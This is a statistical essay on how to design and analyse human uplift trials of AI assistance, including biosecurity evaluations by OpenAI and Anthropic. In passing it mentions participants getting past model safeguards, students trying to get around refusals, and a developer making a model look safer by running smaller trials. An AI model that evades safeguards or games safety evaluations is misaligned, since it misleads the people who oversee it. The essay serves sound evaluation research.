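The best-known objection to this practice is *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), by Herbert H. Clark of Stanford University. Psychologists might test whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. They want a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but their analysis treats only the people as a sample, even though the 40 words are a sample too. If the chosen nouns happen to be easy, the difference can be highly significant and still disappear with other words.

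The scores in the table show how much this can matter. Suppose that researchers want to estimate the average score, which is 40, for people and tasks of this kind:

| What they treat as a sample | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| Neither (15 independent scores) | 4.6 |
| Tasks only | 5.3 |
| People only | 7.0 |
| Both people and tasks | 8.4 |

The last row is 216/5 + 66/3 + 90/15 = 71.2, which has a square root of 8.4. Treating only people as a sample omits the task term, 66/3, and treating only tasks as a sample omits the people term, 216/5, so either approach makes the result look more certain than it is.

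Before mixed models were easy to fit, many researchers ran one test across people and another across items, and accepted a result if both were significant. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) found in simulations that this doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate. Clark's own method combined the F values from the two tests into F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂). For two conditions, each test's F is (effect/SE)². With 20 people and 20 items, an F of 6 in each test has a p-value of about 0.02, but the combined F is 3, which has a p-value of about 0.09.

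In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) proposed mixed models as the general way to account for variation between both participants and stimuli, and showed that ignoring either source causes substantial bias. Wolsiefer makes the same point about tests of implicit attitudes. When researchers ignore the variation between stimuli, their results apply to new people only if those people see exactly the same stimuli.

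In an uplift trial where both arms do the same tasks, task difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but differences in how much the AI helps with each task (sⱼ) do not. If the AI's effect varies between tasks with an SD of 10 points and the trial has four tasks, the SE of the average effect is at least 10/√4 = 5 points, however many people take part. A correct test would then have less than 40 percent power to detect an effect of 12 points. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that such a limit on power is typical when everyone responds to the same items. The limit doesn't apply if the researchers care only about those four tasks.

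The results also depend on which terms researchers include for each person. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) simulated experiments in which people work under both conditions. They found that models with only pᵢ and tⱼ, and no terms for individual responses to the treatment, can produce far too many false positives. They recommend including every such term that the design allows. In a parallel design the data can't separate rᵢ from pᵢ, because nobody works under both conditions.

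### When the model has too few people

*Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017) points out that fitting the fullest model is an option only "when numerically possible". With ten participants, it often isn't possible, and even if the model can be fitted, it can still be wrong.

The estimated between-person variance is often zero even when people differ. Some of the variance in people's means is due to chance, so the calculation subtracts an estimate of that part. If the estimate is larger than the variance of the means, the result is negative and the software reports zero. With ten people in an arm, two tasks each and a true ρ of 0.2, this happens more than a quarter of the time. The model then treats all their answers as independent, which repeats the error of pseudoreplication.

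Confidence intervals can also fail by ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated variances. Many programs multiply the standard error by 1.96 regardless of the number of participants. In a simple comparison with no real effect, this gives false positives almost 7 percent of the time with ten people per arm and almost 9 percent with five per arm, instead of the intended 5 percent.

Small-sample corrections fix most of this second problem. The Satterthwaite method estimates how many independent pieces of information the variance estimates rest on and multiplies the standard error by a larger number when there are few. The Kenward–Roger method also increases the standard error itself. Researchers should combine either one with restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which in effect divides by n − 1 when estimating variances. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides by n, which makes a variance estimated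 from ten people 10 percent too small on average.

These corrections work badly when the variance estimate is zero. In that case, a Bayesian analysis with a weakly informative prior is more useful. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a prior that describes which values of the between-person SD are plausible. On a test marked out of 100, they might use a half-bell curve that puts 95 percent of the probability below 39 points. The analysis then averages over the plausible SDs instead of relying on one estimate, so it never treats people as identical. With ten people, though, the prior noticeably affects the answer, so researchers should show how the results change under a different prior.

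Resampling does not require the researchers to specify a statistical model. They draw ten people at random from each arm, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and calculate the difference between the arms. They repeat this several thousand times, and the SD of the differences estimates the SE. If people did several tasks, the researchers have to draw whole participants with all their answers, because drawing individual answers would treat answers from the same person as independent.

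This method also makes small trials look slightly too precise. In the invented trial with one score per person, it would give a standard error of 8.9 points instead of 9.3. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval would run from about −5 to +29 points, compared with −8 to +32 from the standard formula.

A randomisation test avoids estimating the variance. If the AI had no effect on anybody, each of the 20 participants would have had the same score in either arm. Twenty people can be split into two arms of ten in 184,756 ways, and a computer can calculate the difference between the arms for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one. For the 12-point difference in the invented trial, the p-value is about 0.2, nearly the same as from the standard test.

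The randomisation test gives the right rate of false positives however skewed the scores are, as long as the researchers assigned people at random and keep each person's answers together when they reshuffle the assignments. It can't produce a small p-value if the trial is tiny. Six people can be split into two arms of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. The test also doesn't estimate how much people vary, and strictly speaking its conclusion applies only to the people in the trial.

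For most trials with about ten people per arm, comparing each person's average is a sensible main analysis, with a randomisation test as a check. A mixed model is worth the extra work when people did different numbers of tasks, or when the researchers want the variances to plan the next trial.

### What the graders add

Part of the error comes from grading, and a trial with only one mark per answer can't show how much. If two graders mark the same answers independently, any difference between their marks comes from the graders, because the person, the task and the luck on the day are the same for both marks.

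Suppose that a second grader marks all 15 answers in the table. She gives 5 points more on average, and the differences between the two marks have an SD of 6. The 5 points are a difference in severity. The rest is inconsistency, and since both graders contribute to it, the variance of a single mark is half the variance of the differences:

grading variance = 6²/2 = 18

Of the 90 points of error variance, 18 come from grading and the remaining 72 come from luck or how well the task suited the person.

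Averaging the two marks would halve the grading variance to 9, but the variance of each person's mean would fall only from 246 to 243. The main value of double grading here is to show that grading adds little to the variance, and the researchers could have learned that by double-marking a random sample of the answers.

Differences in severity between graders are a bigger problem than inconsistency because they don't average out over an arm. If one grader marks the AI arm and the more generous one marks the control arm, the comparison is off by the full 5 points. If each participant has a single grader for all tasks, differences in severity look like differences in ability and make ρ too large. Both problems disappear if every grader marks every answer. A solution that takes less grading is to give each grader a random share of the answers from both arms, without telling them which arm each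 answer came from. With enough graders, researchers can also add a random term for the grader to the mixed model.

Language models now often do some of the grading. Grading each answer twice with the same model measures its consistency, but both marks share the model's biases. For example, if the model gives longer answers higher marks and the AI arm writes longer answers, both marks will favour that arm. Comparing the model's marks with a human grader's on some of the same answers can reveal this bias.

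Questions with an answer key don't have grading variance. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 168 of the 210 tasks were multiple-choice questions. But the instructions for the longest task omitted a section worth three of one part's ten points, so the researchers marked that part out of seven. This affected both arms equally, but it made the comparison with AI models working alone unreliable.

### Ten people who gave most of the answers

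The trial by Zhang and colleagues is a good test of these methods, because it looks larger than it is. It had 57 participants, all novices in biology, and covered eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They fell into two groups that worked in very different ways:

| | Non-science group | Science and programming group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 47 |
| Task sets | 6 question sets | 2 coding sets |
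| Conditions | each person alternated between AI and no AI | each person had one condition |
| Attempts, from the planned numbers | about 394 | about 60 |

Ten people therefore account for about 87 percent of the attempts, or roughly 39 each. Most of them were staff paid by the hour. For conclusions about novices in general, the question sets are closer to a trial with ten people than to one with 57. The alternating design removes lasting differences in ability from the comparison, but not differences in how much the AI helps each person. On the question sets, only ten people provide information about those differences.

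The paper wrongly presents its headline odds ratio, 4.16, as a ratio of accuracies, and commentary on the trial has repeated the mistake. For example, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports that novices with AI were "roughly 4x more accurate".

Zhang and colleagues don't write out the model behind the odds ratio and its 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They say only that they adjusted for variability, so readers can't tell whether the model treats people, questions or both as samples. They also don't report the between-person variance, which anyone planning a similar trial would need.

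They do write out the mixed model that they used to compare how people wrote their answers. It has terms for participants, questions and each participant's response to AI, and they fitted it with REML. This is close to the full model above. If the fitting failed, they dropped the term for individual response to AI, which is the omission that Barr and colleagues warn about. If it failed again, they used simpler regressions with standard errors that allow for repeated answers from the same person, but these tend to be too small with only ten people. The final intervals come from simulated draws from a normal distribution, which ignores the uncertainty in variances estimated from few people.

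Parts of this description are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers say they kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. But according to their table, each question in the six question sets went to one or two people, and the two coding sets had only one and three tasks, so no task set would have met these criteria.

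The number of participants is also unclear in some results. The paper reports that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This equals 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part. All the percentages in the same table correspond to fractions of 77 for the AI condition and 68 for the control condition. The researchers probably counted each combination of a person and a task set separately. If so, the 89.6 percent includes some people several times, and it is less certain than it would be with 77 different people.

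The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.25 on the log scale. Suppose that the interval ignores differences in how people respond to AI, and that the log odds ratio varies between people with an SD of 0.5. For ten people, this variation adds 0.5²/10 to the squared standard error. With the multiplier for ten people, the interval becomes 2.2 to 8.0. If the SD is 1, which would mean that the AI helps some people enormously and others hardly at all, the interval is 1.7 to 10.3. Both intervals exclude 1, so the conclusion that AI helped these novices holds up, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

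The benefit also depended on the task. AI raised the average score by 23 percentage points on one question set, by 31 on another and by 61 on one of the coding tasks. On the longest task, people with AI scored 5 points lower than those without, though the difference was not significant. One possible reason is that everyone had received the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. Because the benefit varied so much between tasks, a different choice of eight task sets could have produced a noticeably different average.

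## Does AI help some people much more than others?

Differences in people's skill are separate from differences in how much an AI system helps them. Of two people who would both score 40 alone, one might score 70 with an assistant because she checks its answers, and the other might stay at 40 because he copies its mistakes. A parallel design can measure differences in skill, but it provides little information about differences in how much the AI helps.

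### Why one person's gain stays hidden

A person's gain is her score with the AI minus her score without it. In a parallel design, researchers see only one of the two scores. Here are four invented people and two possible effects of an AI system:

| Person | Without AI | With AI, equal gains | With AI, unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 (+12) | 52 (+32) |
| 2 | 40 | 52 (+12) | 32 (−8) |
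| 3 | 60 | 72 (+12) | 92 (+32) |
| 4 | 80 | 92 (+12) | 72 (−8) |

In both cases, the average gain is 12 points and the scores with AI are 32, 52, 72 and 92. A trial would therefore give the same results whether the AI helped everyone equally or helped half of them and harmed the rest, even with a million people of each type in each arm.

The SDs of the two arms are equal here even though the gains in the last column have an SD of 20 points. The reason is that

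variance with AI = variance without AI + variance of gains + 2 × covariance of gains and scores without AI

If weaker people tend to gain more, the covariance is negative and can cancel the variance of the gains. In the last column, the variance of the gains is 400 and twice the covariance is −400.

The two SDs determine only a range for the SD of the gains, which must lie between their difference and their sum. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the SDs are 20 and 22 points, so the SD of the gains could be anywhere from 2 to 42 points, and part of that variation would be luck on the day.

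If the standard deviations (SDs) of the two arms differ by more than chance can explain, gains vary between people. With ten people per arm, one SD has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant. With 55 per arm, a factor of 1.3 is enough. The conclusion also depends on the scale. An assistant that cuts everyone's working time by 30 percent also cuts the SD of the hours by 30 percent, but leaves the SD of their logarithms unchanged.

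Comparing quantiles gives more detail than comparing SDs. Researchers rank the scores in each arm and compare the lowest score in one arm with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. In the invented trial the differences, from the lowest rank to the highest, are 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, 14, 14, 14, 13 and 13 points. Each difference is between two different people at the same rank, so the smaller differences at the bottom don't show that weak participants gained least. The differences would be individual gains only if the AI left everybody's rank unchanged. In the last column of the table above, the score at every rank rises by 12 points too, although nobody there gains 12.

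Comparing high quantiles shows how good the best tenth of people are with AI compared with the best tenth without it, which can matter more for safety than any individual's gain. But extreme quantiles are hard to estimate. With ten people whose scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of the 90th percentile is about 1.7 times that of the mean.

If researchers want a conclusion only about the people in the trial, the hidden gains also affect the SE of the average effect. The usual formula then overstates the variance of the estimate by the variance of the gains divided by the total number of people. In the invented trial, gains with an SD of 20 points would lower the SE from 9.3 to about 8.2. Researchers can't estimate this term from a parallel design, so they leave it out and their intervals are slightly too wide. *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Rerandomization* (2022) shows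 that, for a given spread in each arm, more varied gains reduce the sample needed to reach a power of 50 percent or more, but can lower the power to detect a small effect.

With a parallel design, researchers can estimate the average gain of a group they define before the trial, such as beginners or people with a degree. Nearly all the evidence on who benefits from AI consists of these group averages.

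### Do weaker workers gain most?

Early trials mostly found that they do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the main ones:

| Trial | Participants | Average effect | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang (2023) | 444 professionals, writing tasks | quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | weaker performers |
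| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | novice or less skilled agents (30–34%), with small effects for the most experienced |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) | 758 management consultants | quality up over 40% | bottom half (43%), against 17% for the top half |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | less experienced developers |

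(The customer-support figures come from a staggered rollout, not from random assignment of individuals.)

Weak performers start lower, so they can show a larger percentage gain than strong performers even if they gain fewer points. This probably doesn't explain the result for the consultants, because the bottom half would have gained fewer points only if it had started below about 40 percent of the top half's score.

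Other studies suggest the opposite, that AI helps stronger performers more. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya. It had 640 participants, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Half received a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the rest received ordinary business-training guides. Over about two and a half months, the assistant had no significant average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 percent better.

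The difference between the two groups' effects was nearly 0.25 SD. With one measurement per person, a trial of this size would have an SE of about 0.16 SD for that difference, so the difference would not be statistically significant. The researchers surveyed the businesses repeatedly, which lowers the SE. The estimates for each group are still less settled than the headline suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues estimated the loss among low performers at about 8 percent.

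High and low performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but low performers more often followed generic recommendations, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without solving their problem. High performers picked out the advice that suited their business.

Cruces and colleagues cite other results that point the same way. In a university debating competition, stronger participants gained more from AI. In an observational study of more than 160,000 software developers, productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, which conflicts with the trials by Cui and colleagues. However, developers in the observational study chose whether to use AI, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of access.

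The largest recent trial of this question, by Cruces and colleagues, supports the early findings. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults read a short business report and replied to an email from a fictional boss, diagnosing a problem and proposing a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers split the participants in advance by education, with the dividing line halfway through a postsecondary degree. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 SD among the less educated and 0.834 SD among the more educated, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.548 to 0.139 SD.

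A ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, but it is not the whole explanation, because scores in the AI arm remained spread out. Heavier use by the less educated does not explain it either, since 81 percent of them used the assistant, compared with 86 percent of the more educated. The researchers also suspected 13 percent of the control arm of secretly using AI, which would make the gains look smaller than they were. About a third of the eligible people assigned to an arm never finished, but the rates were similar in both arms.

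In other workplaces, weaker workers may appear to gain more from AI largely because they use it more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, agents in the lowest fifth by earlier customer ratings had a usage rate of 39.3 percent, compared with 18.3 percent in the top fifth. Even if each use helped everyone equally, access would appear to help the lowest fifth more than twice as much as the top fifth. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of use separately from the effect of access.

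The results may conflict because the tasks differ in whether the AI or the user does the difficult part. When the AI can produce a good answer by itself, anyone who submits that answer does about equally well, so weaker participants gain more. In the Argentine trial, people who used the assistant heavily tended to score high even if they put in little effort. When users have to judge which suggestions are good, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did, more skilled people gain more from the AI.

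*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, gives some support to this explanation. People with AI did much better than people alone on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people, but not on tasks where people outperformed the AI (p = 0.007 for the difference). However, the experiments being compared also differ in other ways, and the analysis covers average gains, not which participants gain within an experiment.

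If the explanation is right, the pattern could change as models improve. A 2026 model might complete a task for anyone who asks, even if only skilled users could get GPT-4 to help with it. Similarly, Anthropic reports that several of the specialists who tried to plan an attack with Claude Mythos Preview in its tests said the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field.

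### Is there a separate skill of using AI?

People who are good at a task may be bad at using AI to help with it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people and separately estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. This requires answers from each person in both conditions, so it couldn't be done in a parallel trial, where each person is in only one. They used item response theory, a family of models that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of each question together, so that someone who happened to get easy questions doesn't appear more able.

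GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. A statistical model with two separate abilities predicted answers better than one with a single ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives this improvement in prediction as 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 10.2. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but not when working alone.

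A trial of students offers more direct but weaker evidence. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days studying how language models work. The AI arm could use only ChatGPT, and the control arm could use anything except a language model. On the final test, the AI arm averaged 0.56 (SD 0.26) and the control arm 0.48 (SD 0.23). The effect of AI varied significantly with students' skill in prompting it and checking its answers (p < 0.05), but not with their grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge (p = 0.2).

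There are several reasons to be cautious about this finding. Twenty people dropped out of the control arm and only nine out of the AI arm, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Testing several traits also raised the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck. Finally, the paper lists the decisive skill among those that students assessed themselves, but later describes it as inferred from their behaviour and not self-assessed.

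Anand and Idan also found that scores varied less among beginners who received an outline of the topic (SD 0.14) than among those who didn't (SD 0.22), and concluded that such guidance reduces inequality. The difference between these SDs is not statistically significant, because with 15 people per group the larger would have to be about 1.7 times the smaller, and it is about 1.6 times.

Experience with AI is a poor measure of skill at using it, because someone can use a chatbot every day without ever checking what it produces. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, previous use of AI did not significantly change the effect of AI, and OpenAI found no relation between previous use and accuracy in a 2024 trial.

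Results differ considerably between users of the same model. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the five protocols that Claude Mythos Preview wrote alone scored between the 50th and 83rd percentile of the twelve that people wrote with its help. So about half of the participants did no better than the model's weakest protocol, and about two of the twelve beat its best. The average score of such a group depends as much on how well the participants use the model as on the model itself.

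### Why small trials rarely find out who gains

A trait that changes the effect of the AI is called a moderator. To test whether education is one, researchers estimate the effect separately for more and less educated participants, then subtract one estimate from the other. This calculation uses four group means instead of two, each from fewer people. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of the result as the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by the number of people in that group.

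Suppose a trial has N people, half in each arm and, within each arm, half with the trait, and scores have a variance of σ². The estimate of the average effect then has a variance of 4σ²/N. Estimating how much the effect differs between people with and without the trait means comparing four groups of N/4 people, so the variance is 16σ²/N and the standard error is twice as large. If that difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as many standard errors from zero, and detecting it with the same power takes 16 times as many people. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) uses the same example and notes that researchers often plan for the average effect but also report smaller ones.

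The table shows the smallest effects, in SDs, that a trial can detect with 80 percent power if all four groups are the same size:

| People in total | Average effect | Difference between two groups' effects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 110 | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1,174 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

A trial with ten people per arm could reliably detect that AI helps one group more than another only if the effect differed by at least 2.7 SD between the groups. A trial of the median size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues would need a difference of 1.1 SD. The Argentine trial could detect its difference of about 0.41 SD because more than a thousand people took part. With ten people per arm, an estimated difference would have to reach 1.9 SD to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would be more than four times as large as a true difference of 0.41 SD.

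Unequal groups increase the error further, because the smallest group contributes most of it. If only four of the 20 people use AI every day, two in each arm, the standard error of the difference rises by another quarter. Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by using test scores directly instead of splitting people into high and low scorers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the factor of 16 falls to about 10.

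A small trial that finds no moderators is little evidence that the AI helps everyone equally. A single significant moderator is also weak evidence that people benefit differently if the researchers tested many.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* suggests that researchers should write down a plausible distribution of gains before they choose a sample size. An average gain of 12 points might mean that everyone gains about 12, or that 40 percent of people gain 30 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, if the AI arm had ten people, there would be about a one in six chance that the AI helped two or fewer of them, which would make the arm's average gain at most 6 points.

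### When the average is the wrong measure

An employer usually cares about the average, since all the employees' work counts. A safety assessment may depend on a few people. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often hinge on rare or adversarial behaviour instead of average effects. If a task is so hard that only people who score above 80 could do harm with the result, the average can be misleading in both directions:

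| Condition | Mean | SD | Share above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Everyone gains 12 points | 52 | 20 | 8.1% |
| Weak participants gain most | 52 | 14 | 2.3% |
| Gains and losses cancel out | 40 | 28 | 7.7% |

The shares assume that scores follow a bell curve. In the third row, the AI adds 12 points on average, but no more people pass 80 than before. In the last row, the average effect is zero, but the number of dangerous people more than triples.

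The evidence that weak performers gain most from AI isn't clearly reassuring or alarming. AI changes little if its help stops short of the level at which someone could do harm, but if it brings beginners up to that level, the number of people who could do harm may grow greatly, because there are far more beginners than experts.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that looked at high scores as well as averages. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, and the students with GPT-4 used the standard one. Everyone did the same five written tasks, and experts graded the answers without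 knowing who had used AI.

On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41 points. On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for increased concern, with GPT-4 than without it. None of these differences was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

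Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the analysis had hidden a real effect. OpenAI had used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests to prevent false alarms. The correction makes sense for researchers who test many outcomes without knowing what to expect. Marcus argued that this trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one uncorrected test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant under such a test.

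OpenAI's correction for multiple tests made effects much harder to detect. It tested five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests. If it divided the significance threshold by 50, a comparison with 25 people per arm could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 SD or larger. A single one-sided test at the usual threshold could detect effects of about 0.7 SD. One test of each group's total accuracy, chosen in advance, would have been a better main analysis. Choosing that test after seeing the results is less convincing, and it's unclear whether the footnote refers to the biologists, the students or both.

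Marcus's other statistical argument is weaker. Among the biologists, the GPT-4 group had more high scores on all five tasks. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting the same side each time, which has a 1 in 32 chance if the side is named in advance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five by luck about one time in six.

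He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. That is four times as many, but only five people reached the threshold in total. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five would still be in the GPT-4 group 17 percent of the time by chance. This task also had the most striking result of the five tasks.

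The biologists gained more than the students, but they had a model that refused fewer requests, while some students spent considerable time trying to get around refusals. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups because its students were more experienced than intended.

OpenAI and Marcus disagreed less about which errors to avoid than their dispute suggests. OpenAI wrote that missing a real risk may be much worse than a false alarm, and that standard tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms. Marcus argued that it would matter enormously if the model helped even one malicious expert past the threshold. The trial can't show how much GPT-4 would have helped such a person, because with 25 people per arm, it is unlikely to have included anyone from the top 1 percent of biologists.

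### Comparing the best of each arm

If the best performers matter most, it seems natural to compare the best result in each arm. But a larger arm is more likely to include someone exceptional. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected best score depends on the number of people as follows:

| People in the arm | Expected best score, in SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
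| 12 | 1.63 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If scores have an SD of 20 points and AI has no effect, the best of twelve people will on average beat the best of six by about 7 points. The AI and control arms of Anthropic's protocol trial with Claude Mythos Preview had these sizes, so a comparison of their best protocols would favour the model even if it gave no help. Researchers can correct this by averaging the best result over every possible group of six from the twelve.

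The best score is also unreliable when the arms are equal. With ten people, its SD across trials is 0.59, almost twice that of the mean. In Anthropic's trial, the best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Claude Opus 4.6 tied, although the Mythos Preview group did better on average. A tie between two individuals is little evidence that the newer model mainly helps weaker users, though that is possible.

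### One strong plan among ten

In Anthropic's other trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic used a best-performer criterion, which a single credible plan could meet if the model had substantially improved it, but no plan did. Anthropic also required the results to be distinguishable from those of earlier models, and the graders found them similar.

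The criterion suits the risk better than an average does, since one workable plan is dangerous however poor the other nine are. But whether anyone meets it depends on how many people take part:

| Share of such people who could produce a qualifying plan | Chance of at least one among 10 | Chance among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 15% | 80% | over 99% |

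If one in twenty biologists could produce such a plan with the model, a trial with ten people would probably include none of them. A developer could also make its model look safer by recruiting fewer people. Anthropic could avoid this by stating what share of people it wants to detect and with what probability, then choosing the number of participants accordingly.

Larger trials are more likely to produce at least one false alarm. If graders wrongly approve 2 percent of unworkable plans, the chance of at least one such approval is 18 percent with ten participants and 64 percent with 50. Requiring several independent graders to agree would reduce that chance.

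It is harder to judge whether the model "substantially" improved a given plan, because the graders see only what the person wrote with the model. A biologist might have written the same excellent plan without it, while someone with a mediocre plan might have achieved nothing alone. A control arm wouldn't reveal individual gains either, but graders who didn't know which arm each plan came from could establish how often such people produce a credible plan without the model.

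## How much noise can baseline tests, matching and selection remove?

Researchers can remove much of the variation between people from a trial if they test participants' skill before it starts. They can use the scores when they analyse the results, assign people to arms, or decide whom to recruit.

### Adjusting for a baseline test

Suppose everyone in the invented trial took a short test without AI before the researchers assigned them to arms. The table shows each person's score on that test and on the main task.

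| Internet alone: test | Internet alone: task | With AI: test | With AI: task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| 48 | 20 | 37 | 29 |
| 25 | 25 | 19 | 35 |
| 41 | 31 | 46 | 44 |
| 52 | 36 | 34 | 50 |
| 38 | 40 | 41 | 54 |
| 35 | 44 | 51 | 58 |
| 61 | 52 | 55 | 66 |
| 47 | 63 | 33 | 76 |
| 63 | 77 | 62 | 90 |
| **Mean: 44** | **40** | **40** | **52** |

The control arm averaged 4 points higher on the baseline test, so it was probably a little stronger to begin with. To correct for this, researchers estimate how test scores and task scores are related within the arms. Here, people who scored one point higher on the test scored about 1.1 points higher on the task. The control arm would therefore be expected to score 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 points higher on the task if the AI had no effect, and correcting for this raises the AI's estimated effect from 12 to 16.4 points.

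The standard error falls from 9.3 to 7.0 points because the test accounts for some of the variation in task scores. The 95 percent interval is now 2 to 31 points instead of −8 to 32. If the AI arm had been ahead by 4 points on the test, the same correction would have lowered the estimate to 7.6 points.

This method is called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), and a trait it adjusts for is called a covariate. If r is the correlation between the covariate and the outcome within the arms, adjustment removes a fraction r² of the outcome's variance. In the example r is 0.7, so adjusting for the test removes about half the variance, which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of people. The last two columns of the next table show the smallest effect, in points, that a trial can detect with 80 percent power if the SD is 20. These figures account for the small loss of precision from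 estimating the relation between test and task.

| r | Variance removed | Worth this many times the people | Detectable effect, 10 per arm | Detectable effect, 20 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0% | 1.0 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 | 12 | 8 |

Most trials gain less from adjustment than the example does. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 574 comparisons from 50 health trials. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3 percent for continuous outcomes, which corresponds to an r of about 0.36, and by only 4.6 percent for yes-or-no outcomes.

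### What to measure beforehand

The best predictor is usually a sample of the task itself. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, cites a review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30 percent of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome, and not always then. Less direct measures of ability do worse. In Lin's own example of 157 men at a Canadian university, adjusting first-year grades for school grades lowered the standard error by only 8 percent, which implies a correlation of just under 0.4.

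When the baseline test is a sample of the trial's task, the variance it can remove depends on ρ, the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks. If ρ is 0.5 and the outcome is a single task, one baseline task removes 25 percent of the variance and four remove 40 percent. No number of baseline tasks can remove more than 50 percent, because the rest is luck on the outcome task. If people do four tasks beforehand and four in the trial, the correlation between their baseline and outcome scores, r, rises to 0.8, and adjustment removes 64 percent. Giving several baseline tasks is practical when each takes half an hour, but if a task takes two days, researchers have to use a short excerpt, which will predict the outcome less well.

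Reports of uplift trials rarely give the correlation between baseline measures and results. Hong and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.95 for nonverbal reasoning in their control arm, which corresponds to an r of about 0.33, so adjusting for it would remove about 11 percent of the variance. Education predicts even less in the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues. If the two education groups were about equal in size, the gap between them accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variance without AI and less than 1 percent with it. A baseline measure can predict much less in the AI arm if the AI compensates for the differences in ability that it measures.

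A quiz on domain knowledge is useful when some participants have studied the subject and others haven't. In a trial restricted to novices, nearly everyone would score close to zero, so the scores would predict little about how participants perform.

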